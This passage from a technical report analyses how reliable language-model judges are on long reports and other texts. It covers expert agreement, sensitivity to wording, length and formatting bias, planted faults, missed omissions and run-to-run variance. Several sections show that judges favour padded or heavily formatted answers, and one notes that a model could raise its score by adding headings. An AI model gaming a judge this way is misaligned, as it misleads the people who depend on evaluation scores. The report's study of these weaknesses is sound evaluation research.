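Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j calls out of k. If p is 0.8, three votes raise the chance of a right verdict to 0.90 and nine raise it to 0.98. If p is 0.3, three votes lower it to 0.22 and nine lower it to 0.10. Voting therefore reduces occasional errors but makes errors more likely on criteria that the judge usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding criteria, and its score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

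### Why the two results differ

Better judges explain little of the gap, because Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took part in both studies. They scored 90% to 92% on the research reports in RuVerBench. With a rubric, the same models scored 0.71 to 0.72 on DeepResearch Bench and 0.52 to 0.57 on RealDeepResearch. (The settings weren't identical, and Peng and colleagues ran all three with extended reasoning.)

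Removing difficult criteria explains only part of the best judge's high score. Peng and colleagues dropped criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or relied on missing information. An example is a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date fixed. But they removed only about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. If they had kept those and the best judge had guessed on every one, its score would have fallen from 94.7% to about 92%. The more important selection happened earlier, when the developers of the source benchmarks wrote criteria that someone could check.

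Whole-text preferences are also harder to judge because two good reports may differ by only a fraction of a point in the experts' scores. A judge that reverses them loses as much as one that prefers a terrible report to an excellent one. Each RealDeepResearch task has 16 reports, which make 120 pairs, and many of these are probably close. A judge checking a single criterion doesn't have to choose between similar reports, though some reports will only partly meet the criterion.

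The studies also treat unusable output differently. When a judge's reply remained unreadable, Peng and colleagues assigned a random yes or no, which is right half the time on average. Chen and colleagues gave no credit for a failed call. RuVerBench's binary labels also don't allow ties.

A judge model's agreement with people can drop when partial answers get their own label. In *DRBench Pro*, a newer benchmark, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels for 3,695 criteria in 12 research reports. They used macro-F1, which averages a score for each label so that common labels don't dominate. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.893 when they merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", and 0.806 when they kept three separate labels. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 0.865 to 0.630.

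In the same study, three experts rated the breadth, depth and overall quality of 72 reports by six systems on 12 topics. Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts on single criteria into matching scores, using a formula that accounts for how the facts in a topic depend on each other. Within each topic, these scores had average Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 with the expert ratings. If there are no ties, that means about 85% to 88% of report pairs were in the experts' order. The scores agreed with experts much more closely than any judge did on RealDeepResearch.

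How the verdicts are combined makes a large difference. For overall quality, the Spearman correlation was 0.83 with the formula and 0.60 with a plain share of criteria met. Every formula was compared on the same 72 reports, so the best figure may be slightly too high. The reports also came from systems that differed considerably in ability, which makes them easier to rank. Even so, combining the answers to many narrow questions can evidently produce a fair ranking of long reports, at least when the experts value the knowledge that the criteria cover.

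### How far experts agree with each other

A judge can't match a group of experts perfectly if the experts disagree. The datasets give very different amounts of information about how much their experts disagree.

| Dataset | Human labels | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Three experts score each report | 68.4% |
| RealDeepResearch | Two annotators score each report, with a third if they differ widely | Intraclass correlation of 0.76 |
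| WritingPreferenceBench | Three annotators score each text | At least two of three agree on every pair |
| SurGE | Two experts rank four surveys | Not given |
| VerifyBench | At least two annotators check each answer | Not given |
| MA | Eight annotators compare each pair | Not given |
| RuVerBench | Two groups label every criterion | 90.4%, kappa 0.81 |

On DeepResearch Bench, judges with a rubric put 69% to 72% of pairs in the same order as the average expert score. If the 68.4% agreement among experts is also the share of pairs put in the same order, the judges agreed with the average expert score slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. This would not show that the judges were better than the experts.

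*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) explains that a group verdict is easier to agree with than any single person's because it removes some of the quirks of individual annotators. Suppose three experts and a judge model each answer 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. Two experts will agree with each other 74.5% of the time. The majority of the three will be right 93.9% of the time, and the judge will agree with that majority 80.7% of the time. The judge's agreement figure is about 6 points higher than the experts', although it is no more accurate than they are. Even a perfect judge would agree with the majority 93.9% of the time. A fairer test would also compare each expert with the consensus of the other experts.

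*FinResearchBench II* (2026) reports that, on criteria for financial reports, judges agreed with humans slightly more often than humans agreed with each other (84.8% against 81.1% on average). Three judges were not unanimous on 616 items, and the human annotators were also split on 371 of those (60.2%). On the 2,867 items where both groups were unanimous, they gave the same answer 98.7% of the time. Much of what looks like judge error may therefore come from criteria that people also interpret differently.

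Expert disagreement is a weaker explanation for the judges' low scores on the other LongJudgeBench tasks. The 0.76 for RealDeepResearch is the reliability of the two annotators' average, which corresponds to about 0.61 for one annotator. The judges' Spearman correlations there were only 0.18 to 0.38. Reliability and Spearman correlation aren't directly comparable, but the gap leaves plenty of room for better judges. On creative writing, at least two of three annotators supported each label, so the average annotator matched the labels on at least 67% of pairs. No judge exceeded 64%, although the annotators had an advantage because their own votes helped set the labels.

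A test of literature reviews shows that the limit can differ between questions about the same text. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had researchers compare pairs of reviews on topics they knew, then gave 500 of the comparisons to the judge Qwen3-235B. When the researchers had no preference, the judge received half a point for either choice, so ties did not push its accuracy below 0.5.

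| Question | Judge and expert | Expert and expert | Judge and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Support for claims | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Structure | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Research suggestions | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

When rating support for claims, the judge agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, so a better judge could hardly have scored higher on this measure. When rating overall usefulness, the experts mostly agreed with each other, but the judge agreed with them much less often. The figures for agreement between experts may rest on only 36 comparisons, since they are all multiples of 1/36.

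The experts ranked reviews written by people first among ten sources, while Qwen3-235B ranked them eighth. The Spearman correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Showing the judges examples of expert decisions raised these correlations to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98, respectively. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a judge favored AI-written stories more than human readers did, and that its scores differed from theirs on all 11 dimensions of creativity.

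Agreement between judges is not a reliable substitute for agreement with people. As the last column of the table shows, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other far more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clearer instructions would help, using material that included 1,000 items from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physicians' verdicts on single criteria. Clarifying the rubrics without human labels made five judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The judges had settled on a shared reading of the criteria that wasn't necessarily the physicians'.

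### When another judge supplies the labels

Expert labels are expensive, and some tests of judges do without them. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models, which score texts during the training of other models. Of its five kinds of task, only mathematical reasoning has labels that come from checking answers by rule. For the other four, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request and scored the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response was better than three rejected ones.

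Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, since a reward model can score higher by sharing the labelling models' biases. The objection is sound, because an accuracy of 75%, roughly the best overall result, measures agreement with a procedure built on two models and does not show how often a human reader would agree. Chen and colleagues also note that the responses average only about 3,000 tokens.

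Despite this circularity, GPT-4o picked the chosen response in only 47% to 60% of cases across the four tasks it had helped to label, where guessing would give 25%. For the labels, it had scored responses against weighted criteria, but in the test it had to pick the best of four directly. The same model can therefore reach different verdicts when the protocol changes.

The judges' accuracy usually fell sharply when they had to score each response separately. On answers based on retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 69.4% accurate when it selected the best response and 6.8% accurate when it scored them one at a time. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, because a case counted as an error if the chosen response tied with any rejected one. The published figures for Claude Opus 4 can't all be right, since its overall accuracy of 58.9% with separate scoring is lower than its accuracy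 on every individual task.

One part of the study avoids the circularity because Huang and colleagues knew which text was better without relying on a judge. They generated texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false statements or harmful phrases into one copy and harmless equivalents into the other. GPT-4o generally became less accurate as the texts grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. A smaller reward model, which outputs only a score, was less affected by length but was most accurate when the error came near the end.

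## Controlled experiments on what moves a score

Comparing scores with expert verdicts shows how often a scorer is right but seldom why it goes wrong, because two reports on the same subject differ in many ways. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they know in advance how the score should respond. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change the score, while adding a false figure to the text should lower it. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judge models, uses both kinds of change. In a sample audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 250 chat items, the judge missed all the planted format violations but was much better at detecting unmet requirements.

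### The same word count in other words

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the phrasing of a length instruction affects how often models obey it. Their test suite, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. For each model, they kept the request, target, settings and checker fixed and changed only the sentence that states the count. Each model answered three times per wording. Because the wordings all specify the same count, the pass rate should not have changed.

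The table pools results from eleven models, with a target of eight words as the example. The last column compares each wording with the plain instruction in the same run.

| Wording | Pass rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% | – |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% | −2.6 |
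| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than eight words | 36.9% | −12.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Use no word count except eight | 18.7% | −30.5 |

The checker splits each answer at spaces and counts the pieces, so there is little doubt about any single verdict. But people usually read a pass rate as a measure of how well models can follow a word count, and here the rate ranges from 19% to 50% depending on one sentence.

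Awkward phrasing doesn't fully explain the drop. All five people asked whether each instruction demanded an exact count said that both the plain form and "no length other than" did, yet the models scored 12 points lower with the second. Negative wording doesn't fully explain the drop either, because positive rewordings also lowered the pass rate. In a separate run with nine models, the pass rate was 54.9% with the plain instruction, 48.2% with a longer positive sentence ("Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words"), and 36.7% with another positive sentence that ended with the number. Zhan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the number's later position, but the number is the tenth word of the first positive sentence and the twelfth of the second, so something else about the phrasing may matter more.

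Wording also affected how often models met a keyword constraint. When six models had to use a given word exactly once, 77.4% of answers passed with a positive instruction and 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction. Most of the extra failures left the word out, as if the models had treated the instruction as a ban. With a permitted range of 8 to 12 words, the drop was smaller, from 89.4% to 80.6%. For answers in JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording instead had the highest pass rate, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive wording.

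Wording can therefore change a ranking. Under "Use no word count except", 24.1% of rankable model pairs swapped places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. Some closely matched models would probably swap places in a repeat run with the same wording, so phrasing probably doesn't explain every reversal.

All the WISE targets are far shorter than a report. Reports rarely need an exact word count, and the results for the 8-to-12-word range suggest that the wording of a length constraint matters less when it allows some tolerance. Still, a benchmark that words each constraint in only one way can't show how much its scores depend on the wording.

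### Ten versions of one prompt

Dong and colleagues rewrote whole prompts instead of single sentences. After correcting the faults in IFEval described earlier, they added nine close variants to each prompt. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a requirement that the checker ignores, and three change the task or a value, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

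The automatic reviewer that screened these variants also caught 2,997 of 3,000 new planted faults, so its high detection rate was not limited to the cases Dong and colleagues had used to refine it.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts in their original form and 78.4% in all ten versions. Some versions made the task harder, for example by adding a requirement or by asking for "around 450" instead of "at least 400". The fairest measure of sensitivity to wording uses only the rephrasings, which should make no difference. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of the prompts.

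Even that drop partly reflects the scoring rule. If a model has a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures are independent, it will pass all four versions 84.6% of the time and all ten versions 65.8% of the time. If it always fails on the same prompts, both figures stay at 95.9%. GPT-5's results fall between these extremes. An all-must-pass score tends to fall as the number of variants grows, so scores can be compared only between tests with the same number of variants.

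The stricter rule, which requires all ten versions of a prompt to pass, separates models that score similarly on the original prompts. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th under the stricter rule.

A pilot experiment in the same study tested lengths closer to those this report covers. Dong and colleagues turned 48 prompts into templates that asked Qwen3-8B for at least, at most or around a given number of words, from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any text that meets the first limit also meets the second.

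### Constraints met by default or in passing

A text can also meet constraints that the model was never given. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, had a language model extract 39 constraints from an existing news article, which is a common way to build such benchmarks. GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote an article of about 500 words from the main task alone, without seeing the constraints, and still met about 20% to 30% of them. When the constraints had to fit two similar articles, which made them more general, the share rose to 50% to 60%. A benchmark without this control gives models credit for following instructions when they would have written the same thing anyway.

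In the same study, Sharma and colleagues kept the constraints fixed and changed the text being checked. Articles written by GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the constraints, according to the judge Claude Sonnet 4. When a model summarized each article to a quarter of its length, the share met fell to 48.4%. They conclude that many constraints had been met only superficially, as when a story simply states that it has a happy ending.

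The drop alone doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A summary of about 125 words has roughly three words for each of 39 constraints, so it must omit many of them. A detail such as a date can also be in the right place without being central. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5 Mini's summaries kept just over half of its original score, while Llama-3 8B's kept less than a third (15.2%, down from 50.7%).

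### Padding an answer

The oldest of these experiments on judge models tests whether extra words raise the score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) selected 23 chat answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased version before the original. A five-item list thus became ten items with every point made twice, so no judge should have preferred it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2. All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

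A year later, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this preference could affect a leaderboard. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and for each one a GPT-4 judge estimates the probability that a model's answer is better than a baseline model's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and then corrected for length.

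| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time just by writing more. The correction uses a regression, which is a formula fitted to the judge's past verdicts:

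win probability = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in general quality between the model (m) and the baseline (b). The second is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction (x).

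After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how the judge would have voted if both answers had been equally long. Suppose the quality term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The predicted win probability is logistic(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 69%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

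The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. It therefore probably removed more bias than useful information, although the evidence for the improvement is modest (p = 0.07). But the formula can't distinguish padding from content, so it also removes part of the penalty when a concise answer omits something the reader needed.

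This matters more for long outputs, where length is often part of the request. If a model writes a few hundred words whenever the baseline writes 20,000, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Correcting for length would also be wrong if the score is supposed to show whether the model wrote the novel it was asked for.

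Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the padding test with newer judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. In another 50 pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used Markdown formatting such as headings or lists. An unbiased judge should call a tie in both tests. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

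| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for short answers amounts to six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The judges' preference for formatting is much clearer, and people seem to share it less. On a sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A model might therefore score higher by adding more headings to its reports, even if the reports are no better.

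Soumik also cut 25 answers short and paired each with its complete version. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs, so they can detect an obviously unfinished text even if some also favour padded answers.

All three studies padded chat answers, so they didn't test whether a judge would notice that section seven of a 10,000-word report repeats section two, a more typical form of padding in long outputs.

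### One fault in a research report

Other experiments damage a text and check whether its score falls. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple code to cut off the end of a text, shuffle its sentences, change its numbers, remove its names or repeat sentences. These edits are easy to make in many languages, but a careful reader would spot most of them at once.

In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues planted subtler faults in reports by research agents, which are systems that search the web and write up the results. They used a language model to rewrite one passage of each report so that it contained a specific fault, such as an unsupported claim or a missing piece of evidence, and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. For each of 200 pairs, the judge scored both versions separately, and it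 succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

The best of 14 judges, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.4 and 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. As in LongJudgeBench, a tie counts as a failure, and one bad paragraph may not be enough to lower a long report's score from 8 to 7.

Wang and colleagues also had four judges score the reports in chunks, with and without a rubric with a separate mark for each aspect of quality.

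| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Chunks, no rubric | Chunks, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |

Scoring in chunks and using a rubric each helped every judge, and combining them raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 12.5% to 56.9%. A faulty passage makes up more of a chunk than of the whole report, so it should have more influence on the score. But both changes probably also reduce ties, since averages of several marks are less likely to be equal. A judge that guessed at random and never tied would succeed on half the pairs, so 56.9% may be only slightly better than guessing. A judge that succeeds on only 12.5% because it often ties may still judge well in the few cases where its scores differ. Scoring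 the same unedited report twice would help separate the two explanations by showing how often one copy outscores the other through noise alone.

Wang and colleagues found that scoring the whole report was better than scoring it in chunks for faults such as drifting off topic, which may not be visible in any single passage.

### Length and position

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models can detect contradictions in stories. They took a fact from the first act of a published story, had a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. The tested models classified each story as containing a contradiction or not. About half of the stories were unedited, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy.

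| Model | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 56% |

English majors scored 76% on a sample of the shorter stories. The longer set has 200 stories, so a model that guessed would usually score between 43% and 57%, and o1 is the only model in this table clearly above that range. Longer reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 63% on the short stories and 45% on the long ones.

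Length alone may not explain the drop, because the two sets contain different stories and the longer set is all fairy tales. Models sometimes mistook magic for a contradiction, which could be a greater problem in that set. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, so the absolute scores probably understate what current judges can do.

The test by Huang and colleagues described in the last section separates the effect of text length from that of error position more cleanly. It has 7,200 pairs, with texts of eight lengths for each of 100 requests and errors at evenly spread points. GPT-4o did worst on errors in the middle of a text, and the smaller reward model did best on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest the reward model's pattern may come from its training, because the two texts in a training example start with the same request and differ only after it.

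*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar pattern in financial documents. Models detected errors most easily in the final third, less easily in the first third and least easily in the middle. If judges of long reports behave the same way, they would be more likely to miss a wrong cost for the flood barrier in the third of five sections than in the last.

### Missing content

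A judge model may be worse at detecting what a text leaves out than what it gets wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clinical notes summarising doctor-patient conversations. The judge read each note with the transcript and scored it. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other included, and in 202 pairs, one note had an added or altered statement. The flawed note in each pair should have received the lower score.

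Across eight judge setups, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (chance is 50%). When the judges saw one note at a time, none flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote didn't solve the problem. The weakness may be specific to models, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

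Their explanation is that an omission leaves nothing in the text for the judge to point at. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but this still missed most of the notes with omissions. With separate calls, the method detected 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. With a single call, it detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

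This gives benchmark designers a good reason to write rubric criteria that name the required content. If the criterion is "Does the report explain why the town needs the barrier?", the judge can look for that explanation. With "Is the report complete?", the judge has to work out what should be there, and when the subject is open-ended it has no transcript to compare the report with.

### Planted faults and natural ones

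A detection rate for planted faults may not apply to the faults that models make on their own. Some experiments probably use faults that are too easy to detect. Ahuja and colleagues kept a contradiction only if a model recognised it in at least four of five attempts when shown the altered lines, and most human annotators then agreed. This removes edits that failed to create a contradiction, but also contradictions too subtle for the model to recognise.

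Fox and colleagues had a similar problem with omissions. In the complete notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact was still there in another form. A test with only complete omissions would therefore over-represent facts that a note mentions once. Neither of the two improved methods worked when a full restatement of the fact remained under another heading. Reports with summaries and conclusions also repeat facts, so a section can lack an important finding that the report mentions elsewhere.

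The alarm thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on their planted omissions also did not transfer to notes from commercial products. After they recalibrated the single-call method on those notes, it still found more omissions than the best ordinary judge, with half the false-alarm rate. The ranking of the methods transferred better than their detection rates.

Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Wang and colleagues made small, fluent edits to only one passage, but a bad report usually has several faults. A judge that misses each fault half the time would detect at least one of five independent faults 97% of the time. It could therefore rank good reports above bad ones and still be unreliable at checking a particular claim.

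The way researchers count a detection can also change the result. In *FLAWS* (2025), models search scientific papers for inserted errors and list the passages they suspect. Another language model decides whether each passage matches the inserted error, and one match counts as success. A model that lists more passages has more chances to succeed, so its detection rate means little without a limit on the number of passages or a count of its false alarms.

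## Repeated runs and swapped judges

The score of a long text can change even when the request stays the same. The writer model may produce a different text on the next run, the same judge may score an identical text differently the second time, and a different judge may give a score that matches neither. Each source of variation needs its own test, because stability in one doesn't show that the other two are stable.

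### Running the writer model again

VOLTBench, from *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, measures the first source by giving a model the same instruction five times. The table shows the length variation coefficient (standard deviation divided by mean) for the 100-chapter novel, which has a target length of about 20,000 words.

| Model | Mean words | Mean chapters | Length variation |
|---|---|---|---|
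| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2.00 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 20.67 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4.33 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10.33 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7.00 | 33.9% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.00 | 45.4% |
| Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 40.75 | 55.5% |

A LongWriter-8B run one standard deviation below the mean has about 3,450 words, and a run one standard deviation above it has about 9,190. Under VOLTBench's accuracy formula, these runs would score 17 and 46, so a single run is weak evidence of how this model handles the request.

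The coefficients are rough. If lengths follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 17% from five runs is compatible with a true value between about 11% and 55%. Some rows also seem to rest on fewer than five runs. Average chapter counts of 4.33 and 40.75 can't come from five runs, but they can come from three and four runs respectively.

The two steadiest models in the table wrote less than a tenth of the requested length. This is the "pseudo-stability" mentioned earlier. The paper's example comes from a HelloBench test with ten runs per request. The unmodified model averaged 913 words when asked for 16,000, with a standard deviation of 174, and 870 words when asked for 2,000. Its length was steady because it stopped at about the same point whatever the request. With a decoding method that stops it from ending early, the same model averaged 16,158 words with a standard deviation of 1,212. That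 is seven times the unmodified model's standard deviation, so this measure alone makes the model that fell far short of the requested length look more stable.

Dividing by the mean corrects this comparison, giving coefficients of 19% for the short texts and 7.5% for the long ones. It doesn't help with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose 176-word novels have the lowest coefficient in the table.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, doesn't prevent early stopping either. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5-7B still stopped after roughly 1,300 words when asked for 50 chapters. The paper also reports a test at temperature 0, but its averages for 100-chapter requests (445 words and 10.3 chapters) are identical to those in the main results, so this test may not be a separate experiment.

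Benchmarks with many requests can average out some of this variation without repeating any of them. To find out how many LongWeave samples are enough, Xiao and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B on 20 to 200 of them. They write that with more than 100 samples, results converged to within 0.15 points. That figure describes the reported standard deviations, but the average total still varied between 29.6 and 30.1. The paragraph-reordering score rose from 54.7 with 20 samples to 60.1 with 200, although its standard deviation never exceeded 0.9. The standard deviations therefore seem to miss most of the variation that comes from the choice of samples.

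A total score can also stay steady while its parts change a lot. In LongWeave's main results, the same model scores 46.8 for code fixing and 52.5 for paragraph reordering. In the 200-sample stability test, it scores 37.0 and 60.1. The two differences nearly cancel, and the totals are 30.6 and 30.1.

### Asking the same judge twice

Judge models give the same verdict on repeated runs far more reliably for narrow questions than for preferences. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 marked 510 rubric criteria on answers about codebases five times each, and all five verdicts matched for 99.2% of the criteria. In *FinResearchBench II*, which uses longer texts, the judge marked every criterion for a financial report in a single call, and three such calls gave the same verdict on 91.0% of criteria.

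Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three open models on other kinds of verdict, running each judgment three times. When Qwen3-32B chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it gave the same answer all three times in only 61.3% of cases. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and works for any number of raters. On this task, alpha was 0.56 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.1-70B, well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly treat as good. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, a yes-or-no question, alpha was 0.79 for Qwen3-32B and 0.33 for Llama 3.1-70B.

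*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that most of the instability in repeated verdicts came from a minority of pairs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of short answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. About a third of the pairs produced no disagreement, while one reached 56%. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, which both judges scored at about 9.3 or 9.4 out of 10, so the judges often had little reason to prefer either.

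Two runs disagree more often than these percentages suggest. If a judge's verdicts on a pair of answers split 80 to 20, a second run contradicts the first 32% of the time. However, Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips probably reflect position bias rather than chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes a judge more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since it can repeat a wrong verdict. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was 79.4% for a single run on average, 79.2% with randomness switched off, and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern.

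Repeated votes help most when the judge is already nearly consistent. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of three votes matched the 50-vote majority 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. The 15 less stable pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90%.

Small changes in a judge's scores can change which candidate wins. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight versions of each of 39 tables, three times each. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of versions, and the highest and lowest differed by 2.6 points on average. Yet the same version or versions scored highest all three times for only 41.0% of the tables.

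Scores averaged over many texts vary much less between runs than scores for single texts. *RubricAtlas* (2026) scores research reports against criteria drawn from expert reports. A repeat run on 100 reports implied random variation of about 4.1 points in a single report's score, which shrinks to about 0.42 points in a system's average across 98 tasks. Part of this variation comes from a change in the prompt's wording between the two runs.

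Whether such noise matters depends on the gaps between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated each judge-based measure ten times on 200 cases per task. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but similar to the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

### Six judges, one model

Xiao and colleagues tested how much LongWeave's scores depend on the judge by having six models score the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. Only four of the seven tasks use a judge.

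| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B (default) | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | 51.6 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Biography | 59.9 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| Sales report | 13.5 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| News article | 20.0 | 28.9 | 20.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Total, all seven tasks | 31.8 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 24.0 |

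The paper summarizes the result as a "performance fluctuation variance of 0.45" for models like DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini. That number is the variance of those three judges' totals alone, which have a mean of 31.05 and an average squared distance from it of 0.455. The same calculation gives 12.1 for the totals of all six judges, and 57 for the three judges' scores on the news task.

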